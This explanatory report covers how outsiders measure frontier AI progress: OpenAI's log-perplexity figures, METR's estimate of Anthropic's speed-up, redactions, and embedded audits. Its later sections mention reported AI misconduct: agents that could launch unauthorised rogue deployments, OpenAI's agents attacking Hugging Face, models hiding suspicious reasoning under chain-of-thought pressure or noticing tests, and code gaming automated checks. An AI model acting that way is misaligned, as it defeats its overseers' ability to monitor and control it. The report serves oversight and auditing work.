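OpenAI attributes less of the fall in error to automation than to research and computing, but says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI divides the credit, because the chart shows how far the error fell but not how much compute each model used. With both numbers, analysts could estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods.

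### What outsiders had expected

In late 2024, news reports claimed that labs were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the modest compute used to train GPT-5 seemed to confirm this. Later that year, Transformer argued that labs had only paused the scaling of pretraining. Data centres took time to build, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, which made larger pretraining runs less urgent. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also insisted that "pre-training isn't dead".

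OpenAI's chart supports those who predicted a pause. The sceptics were right that pretraining at OpenAI had improved little since GPT-4, but wrong if they thought it had reached a limit. The chart also fits Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would resume the growth in compute, although better methods could have produced the same fall with less compute.

The timing of the recovery would have been harder to predict. Making models 100 times larger every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, You told Transformer, and he thought that unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years might be feasible, with about five times more capacity each year. Outsiders could not have used either calculation to predict when OpenAI's researchers would find better methods.

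Some users had looked for clues in the released models by asking them about events from successive months. A sudden change in accuracy could mean that a lab had pretrained a new model. GPT-5.2 seemed less accurate than GPT-5.1 about some months. Different pretraining could explain this, but OpenAI could also have trained GPT-5.2 to guess less often. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures avoid this problem because they measure the pretrained model before post-training changes how it answers.

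### Why tokenizers matter

A *tokenizer* is a program that divides text into tokens. Labs use different tokenizers, and log-perplexity is an average per token, so two labs can get different figures from equally good models. A tokenizer that cuts text into small pieces gives the model more predictions to make, many of them easy. For instance, the second half of a long word is usually obvious from the first.

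Researchers can correct for this by measuring the error over a unit of text that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The usual choice is the byte, the space a computer needs to store a plain English letter:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, converts the error into bits. Multiplying by the number of tokens per byte then gives the average error per byte of text. The table compares two invented models on the same 1,200-byte file.

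| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 300 | 400 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Total error | 390 bits | 433 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Model B has the better log-perplexity but is the worse predictor. Its errors are smaller on average, but they add up to a larger total because it makes a third more predictions.

OpenAI's own chart may have this problem. thezvi notes that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer's vocabulary was about twice as large, and larger vocabularies usually divide text into fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a later model's log-perplexity of 0.91 would equal about 0.86 with the old one. The flat stretch would then hide some progress. A tokenizer change couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI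 made another one.

### Other weaknesses of the measure

Log-perplexity reflects only pretraining, so two labs whose models have the same log-perplexity could have very different products. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its log-perplexity unchanged.

The figure also depends on how well the training data match the test. A model trained on more programs would probably do better on OpenAI's code than an equally intelligent model trained on more novels. Measuring in bits per byte doesn't correct for that. Labs could test on several kinds of text, but that text would have to be absent from every lab's training data.

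The lowest possible score is also unknown. It must be above zero, because even a perfect predictor could not always guess a programmer's next choice. How much an improvement matters depends on this minimum. If it were 0.30, GPT-4 would have been 0.61 above it, and the later fall of 0.15 would have removed about a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have removed well over half. Pachocki expects scores to improve more slowly near the minimum, while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability, so an outsider could easily mistake the smaller gains for a slowdown in progress.

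Pachocki regards lower log-perplexity (better prediction) as the source of new abilities. thezvi accepts his account of the sudden success in mathematics but questions how much better prediction contributed to it, because many other things were improving at the same time. Models with different log-perplexities but the same post-training would provide better evidence than a chart of one company's models, which can't settle the question.

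### Toby Ord's doubt about the curve

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's curve has its shape only because of how the company measured it. Thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI has admitted that it held back only a small amount of data for the test.

Random error alone probably couldn't produce such a large fall. If the test had 100,000 tokens and their errors typically varied by about 2, the average would be uncertain by only about 0.006. The true uncertainty would be greater because tokens from the same program tend to resemble each other. But all the models were tested on the same tokens, so an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them similarly.

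Bias is more plausible. A small sample might contain a lot of one kind of code, and OpenAI might have added more of that kind to its recent training data. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, newer models might also be especially good at predicting its style. Either would lower the figure without an equal gain in general ability.

OpenAI could test this by publishing the same series for ordinary prose. If that series showed a similar fall in 2026, the codebase would be a much less likely explanation. Pachocki suggested that general text could help compare the earliest GPT models with modern ones.

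### Microsoft's figure and the other labs

Microsoft soon followed OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced in a post that thezvi reproduces that its pretrained model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test. He described this as "in the same ballpark" as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders also learned roughly how that OpenAI model scored.

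The comparison is unusually direct because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test and both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman acknowledged that most labs could not do the same, calling Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data "a special case". He suggested that they find other test data and report bits per byte. The score doesn't show that Microsoft's finished products are as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two companies may post-train their models differently. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement without the test data and the pretrained models.

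Other labs gave outsiders nothing comparable in their early responses. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned around the same time that people might lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, but the article mentions no figures for Meta's models. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. They are right, because a model can predict a false statement very well if people often repeat it.

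Anthropic had not published its figures by the end of November. Nathan Calvin, who had previously criticised the company, suspected that the figures were in the unredacted version of METR's report, though he had no private information. He argued that they couldn't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had published its own. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing, and Anthropic's figures might reveal something that OpenAI's did not.

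The law may also have delayed Anthropic from publishing. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", during which companies limit what they say, until 14 December. thezvi thought a new figure might also prompt investors to ask why it was missing from the share-sale documents. Anthropic's silence in November was therefore weak evidence about its progress. Silence well after the quiet period would be stronger evidence, particularly if several competitors had published by then.

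Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. thezvi wanted figures even from labs whose models nobody could compare with others, because the change from one model to the next would still be useful. For example, a lab that reported 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 for three successive models on its own test would show that its progress had sped up, even if those scores weren't comparable with a rival's 0.75 on a different test.

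### The proposal for common limits

OpenAI published the figures partly to persuade other labs to limit development together. Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go below a certain level, defined by perplexity "and other measurements", until they could better understand and monitor AI systems. They would then agree on another limit and safety goal.

One possible goal is to find a replacement for reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Pachocki expects existing checks to become less reliable as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He also wants labs to agree on how to test advanced models, and how to challenge each other's arguments that a model is safe, before anyone starts using it.

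He worries most that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining. He points out that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks AI could make many fundamental advances in quick succession as early as 2027. AI would help safety research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

A limit on log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has one clear advantage over a limit on compute because it would still apply if labs improved their models through more efficient methods rather than more compute. In a post that thezvi quoted, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, said perplexity was better than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

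OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, so a lab can estimate before a large training run whether the model's error would cross an agreed level. Labs can't predict most abilities this way and may discover them only after training.

But the limit would miss progress in post-training. If labs had agreed in 2023 to stay above 0.90, the rule would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved up to GPT-5.2. The "other measurements" would have to cover that progress, and Pachocki didn't specify them. A lab might also evade the limit by choosing a tokenizer or training data that worsened its score without making its model much less capable.

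The OpenAI chief scientist's proposal for industry limits tied to perplexity included no initial limit or starting date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal also did not define the safety goal, explain how to measure it or name anyone to verify it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported common limits and suggested that labs discuss perplexity as part of their commitments under the voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Someone outside the labs would need access to each pretrained model, and to test data the lab had never seen, for a limit to be binding.

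## Do released models show how fast the frontier is moving?

The last model on OpenAI's log-perplexity chart was an internal one, so outsiders who could test only released models would have missed the newest improvement. Outsiders learn about the frontier late because a lab usually finishes a model some time before releasing it, and independent researchers then need time to test it and publish their findings. METR avoided both delays in its review of Anthropic because the company gave it scores for unreleased models. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Scores for the released models alone suggested a smaller speed-up and were also consistent with a one-off jump.

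### From internal model to release

Labs seldom announce when they finish a model, but outsiders can work out the minimum delay between finishing and release if the lab publishes a result from the model before releasing it, or if a reviewer reports when training ended. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with the dates for Anthropic's models that The Indian Express took from METR's report.

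| Model | Earliest public evidence of it | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results shortly before August 2026 | Began in early September 2026 | At least a month |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended in August or September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | At least a month |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | At least three months |
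| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal score in July 2025 | Unreleased in February 2026 | At least six months |
| Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" | Dates from 2022 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | About four years |

Excluding the 2022 model, which Anthropic may never release, these delays range from about one month to more than six. All are minimums, because Astra existed before it produced its results and the other models were still unreleased at the dates shown. Averaging the delays of released models alone would give too low a figure, because it would leave out the models that labs kept longest.

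A lab can withhold a model for months and still be only slightly ahead of what the public can use. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each shared a date on METR's chart with a public model and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay took each pair to be versions of one pretrained model. If so, Anthropic kept Model 2 private for months while selling a model that was almost as good. Model 4 scored high enough that dprkay guessed it belonged to Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models.

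Labs can also get more out of a released model than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, in a post that thezvi quotes, loosely estimated that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. Few customers could run 10,000 agents on one problem, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

### From release to published research

An academic experiment on a released model can take months to design, run and write up. By then the lab may have replaced the model.

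A trial that METR reported in the summer of 2025 shows how quickly a sound result can become outdated. Software developers did some real tasks with AI tools and others without. They thought the tools made them faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with them. METR called the result a snapshot of what AI could do in early 2025 in one setting. Anyone who cites it in November 2026 as evidence about current tools is relying on systems more than a year and a half old.

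The delay before a model's release adds to the delay before a study of it is published. Suppose a lab begins using a model internally in January and releases it in April, and a study of it appears in December. By then the model is 11 months old. If the lab has doubled its pace, it has made as much progress in those 11 months as it once made in 22.

Organisations that test models full time can publish sooner, but they are running out of tests that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results for public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

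### Delays and the measured rate

A constant delay between building and releasing models hides a speed-up only for the length of the delay. If labs release every model four months after building it, released models improve at the same rate as internal ones did four months earlier.

The rate of progress measured from released models is wrong when the delay between building and releasing them changes. Suppose a lab's delay grows from two months to six over a year. At the start of the year, the public has the lab's best model from two months earlier, and at the end it has the best model from six months earlier. The year's releases therefore cover only eight months of internal progress, and a true speed-up of 1.9 times would look like a speed-up of about 1.3 times. If the delay shortened instead, the lab would appear to be progressing faster than it was.

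According to Brinsa, METR avoided this error by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. That put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data, which included:

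- benchmark scores and capability index values for internal models, with sample tasks and what Anthropic spent on running agents to do them
- past figures for algorithmic efficiency and for the strength of models in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute, headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own

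METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand which topics METR would cover in its interviews with Anthropic staff, and they left out the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up met the reviewers frequently, collected data for them and commented on their analysis.

METR's reviewers worked from records and interviews. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so any mistake in Anthropic's own testing would have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

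One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

### How METR calculated the rate

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. An index of this kind estimates how hard each test is as well as how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores grew before and after October 2025:

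speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, meaning that Anthropic progressed almost twice as fast as before. With the recent trend of 29 points a year that dprkay used, the earlier rate would have been about 15.

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up, which means a year would contain between 18 months and nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa reports. At 1.1, progress would hardly have sped up, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish that Anthropic's pace doubled.

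The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case rivals' scores are a poor measure of its progress.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index result. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed. The team had initially had reasons to doubt that any large speed-up was possible, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of them changed their minds, which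 suggests that the private evidence was fairly strong, though readers have to rely on METR's account of it.

### The estimate without unreleased models

Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, a small difference given how uncertain both figures are, but it also changed the shape of the trend.

thezvi had doubted that Anthropic's progress in 2026 was only a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a return to the old pace, but considered this a valid reading of the public models. The internal models kept to the steeper trend, which made a lasting change more likely.

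A one-off jump in scores and a lasting increase in the pace of improvement would lead to very different forecasts. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose 15 points a year before October 2025. If they then jumped 14 points once and kept rising at the old pace, the total gain would be 29 points after one year and 44 after two. If the pace instead rose to 29 points a year and stayed there, the gain would also be 29 points after one year, but 58 after two. Outsiders who saw only the first year's releases might not be able to tell which had happened.

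There could also have been both a jump and faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the scores quite well. When dprkay assumed that Mythos took ten weeks to affect later models, the figure became 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and had reached twice that rate only recently. These are one person's fits to a small number of points with wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledged that the apparent change might be noise.

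### Earlier estimates and forecasts

Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates earlier in 2026 had put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. Epoch believed a faster trend had begun in early 2024, so Mythos could be on trend and still represent rapid progress. Todd pointed out that Anthropic's own index, which probably used more internal tests, complicated the comparison. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up overall progress much.

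thezvi collected some of the other figures and was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The table sets them beside METR's.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before thezvi wrote | At least 1.5 times |
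| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from benchmark scores with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's August report was about how much AI sped up the company's research, whereas METR's figures were about how fast the models improved, whatever the cause. Still, Greenblatt's forecast is at or below the bottom of METR's range, so anyone who relied on it would probably have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

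thezvi also judged that the speed-up had come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. He added that a naive extrapolation would put full automation less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will itself keep growing, and METR's estimate of the average rate over the past year can't establish that.

### What caused the speed-up

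METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress. Compute could still have contributed to progress overall. If Anthropic kept increasing its compute at the old rate, that would explain the old pace of progress but not the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

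The interviews show how AI could have had such an effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they tried far more ideas. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people and could not yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model, though they saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

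Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain through emoji votes on Slack, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Such self-reports could be badly wrong, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

The polls could also be accurate even if the pace of progress has only doubled. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. Improving a model would then take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time. Progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, even though every employee was 12 times as productive at their own tasks.

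### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much for anyone to keep it safe. In May, METR (2026), which had criticised an earlier report, reviewed the February one and concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. Among other problems, the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

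The August report addressed a partial speed-up, but its public version stated more firmly than the private one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. METR thinks Anthropic would have told readers more by calling the private indicator of 1.97 roughly two rather than less than two.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But a reader of the public report would reasonably conclude that Anthropic was still below its warning threshold, while a reader of the private report would think, as METR did, that Anthropic might have crossed it.

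Outsiders learned of that possibility on 5 November, nearly four months after the models' date of 15 July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. METR thought those models posed little risk, so this delay probably did no harm, but a similar delay would matter much more if a future model were dangerous.

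### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. The redactions left METR's highest-level conclusions in place.

METR's table of withheld evidence lists important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but METR could not give the findings. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private. In one passage that dprkay quotes, an Anthropic researcher gives a favoured explanation for the company's progress, which appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can tell that this researcher did not attribute the speed-up mainly to AI, but they can't judge whether the alternative explanation is convincing.

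METR's findings on bottlenecks have the same problem. The reviewers saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But they were not confident in this conclusion, and had changed their minds about the various bottlenecks several times as they received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't see what changed the reviewers' minds.

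METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to fit the withheld evidence together, and outside experts might have read it differently. Without access to it, those experts cannot compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions. They can examine the benchmark analysis most closely. thezvi inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish.

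Readers also have to trust that METR would criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In this case it did criticise the redactions, at the top of the report.

### Reasons to doubt that Anthropic's pace doubled

The AECI favours tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Much of a researcher's work, including choosing what to investigate next, has no such test. When METR gave an AI agent some of the software tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer. If Anthropic's models are improving mainly at tasks that a computer can grade, their general abilities may be growing more slowly than the index suggests.

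Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that benchmarks select clear-cut tasks and miss the messiness of real jobs. He cites internal OpenAI figures on the length of real tasks that its AI could complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements had implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has released less than OpenAI. His evidence therefore weakens the link between benchmarks and real work but doesn't directly test METR's estimate for Anthropic. A company could also double its pace and still fall short of an ambitious forecast.

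However, METR saw evidence that growth in the AECI had at times understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

The baseline could instead be too low, since METR thought Anthropic might have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal rate would have been 20 points a year rather than 15, the recent rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. That would matter for Anthropic's safety threshold, which compares current progress with the company's fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. It matters less for predicting how capable the next model will be, because Anthropic would be gaining 29 points a year in either case.

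Benchmarks might also produce a misleading trend. dprkay suggested that the index may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers may train their models with those benchmarks in mind. Many of Anthropic's tests are also close to saturation, which leaves fewer questions that distinguish strong models from each other.

METR's estimate, even if correct, covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026, which suggests that OpenAI sped up too, but that figure measures only pretraining and can't be converted into points on Anthropic's index. To find out whether the whole frontier had accelerated, outsiders would need scores on the same tests for unreleased models from several labs, and the date each lab's staff began using each model.

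On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks". In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said it would cover the speed of progress inside the company and where Anthropic stood against its safety policy. The people writing it would have full access to the evidence, but they would also have the same reasons as before to withhold it. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the index score and date for each internal model, so that other analysts could refit the trend, and explained why Anthropic had put the speed-up below two in its August report.

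## What can reviewers with inside access establish for the public?

METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only because the company showed it private records. Reviewers with this access can find mistakes in a lab's reports and tell the public whether unpublished evidence supports a claim. But the lab usually decides what they see, and it can stop them from publishing some of it.

### From the agreement to the published report

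A review with inside access starts with a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends settling in advance what the reviewers may see, how they must protect it, how they will stay independent and what legal protection they have. The developer has the most power at this stage. Unless a law requires the audit, it can refuse a review or agree only if it can limit the subject and approve the reviewers. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

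The reviewers then gather evidence from the developer's computer systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three, because reviewers can check one against another, for instance by asking staff whether they follow a written procedure. The developer can turn down requests. OpenAI, for example, will decide whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two have agreed. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know about the gaps.

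Reviewers can also run out of time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI planned for the investigation to last two days and later agreed to six. The reviewers could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

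Next, the reviewers normally give the developer their full findings in private. The developer can point out factual errors and ask for redactions. It may also want time to fix problems before the public hears of them. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September 2026 included allowing time for such fixes. If the contract has an exit clause, the developer can withdraw at this point and block the findings altogether.

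Reviewers usually control the conclusions and wording of their published report, while the developer decides what confidential information it can include. The reviewers can often say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, but not what it removed. They may therefore be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion but not the best evidence for it.

### Three reviews by METR

METR carried out three reviews between August 2025 and May 2026 on quite different terms.

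| | Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | Anthropic's report on automated research (May 2026) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Harm that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might cause by acting against their developer's intentions | Catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
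| **What METR saw** | The unredacted report, an internal critique, test data and answers from staff | Unpublished material, some of it from an earlier review | Each company's most capable internal models and unpublished information about them |
| **What METR concluded** | The risk was low | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not highly robust ones |
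| **What METR could publish** | Its review, after Anthropic had checked it for confidential information | Its original review and an updated one | Its report without the companies' approval, but not information they wanted to keep private |

### The sabotage review of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider's questions can correct a lab's account. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its own judgement. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR knew about every surprising innovation that affected the model's capabilities.

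METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out rather than stop behaving badly. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

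METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one employee may not know enough to contradict a company's answers. METR could not publish the answers, so readers know which questions it asked but not most of the replies.

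Anthropic fixed many of the problems that METR raised. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR published only its opinion of the last draft, so readers did not learn what most of the earlier issues were.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found that the redactions were fairly small and justified on balance, and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

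The redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned capabilities, specifically how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 and how far Anthropic had scaled up *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The size of that increase would be very useful to outsiders estimating a lab's progress. METR saw Anthropic's estimate of the increase but could not directly verify it, and the public learned only that METR had seen it.

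### Agreement without adequate evidence

In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. But a simple verdict would have hidden from the public that METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field.

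A lab can therefore reach the right conclusion from weak evidence, but in its next report, the same weak evidence might support the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. METR advised Anthropic to improve its staff survey and report other signs of progress that might give earlier warning.

METR also published two versions of this review. The first covered Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the second covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the first. Unlike with the sabotage review, readers could compare the two versions to see which criticisms Anthropic had accepted.

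### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered companies rather than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared information on how they used AI internally and trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what unpublished information METR could use in the public report.

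METR examined whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from released models alone, because it depended on how companies used unreleased ones.

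None of the four companies could veto the report, and METR showed them a draft only a week before the planned publication date. But each could remove or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admitted that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note, so a passage with no marked redaction may still be incomplete.

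Each company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and dropped out. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so the report was little help in judging which lab had the most capable models.

### What to publish, and what it costs

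Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of publication. More detail helps the public, but makes a voluntary review less attractive to the developer.

| What the public gets | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even news of the review | The developer risks no leaks or embarrassment and may allow deeper access | The public can't judge the review or press the developer to fix problems |
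| The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | The public knows that a review took place | People may take the review itself as a sign that all is well |
| A summary of the findings, the access and the limitations | The two sides have less text to check for secrets | Readers can't examine the evidence, and the two sides may argue about what to leave out |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can judge the reasoning, and other labs can learn from it | It takes more work and may expose weaknesses or trade secrets, so developers may refuse |

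They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Developers would also publish which recommendations they accepted, when they would act on them and why they rejected any others.

Even a long report may leave out the key evidence, as METR's November report on Anthropic did after the redactions. Charnock and colleagues consider length less important than clear commitments about what the public will see and a guarantee that the developer can't block the findings.

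An exit clause weakens even a promise of full publication. Suppose ten labs agree to detailed reviews and three go badly. If those three labs withdraw silently, the public will read seven favourable reports and may conclude that every lab passed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab with an exit clause should still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would then see three reviews without findings and have good reason to be suspicious.

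### Levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same verdict with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a review deserves. The levels differ in how much the reviewers can see, how much they take on trust and how much of the company they examine.

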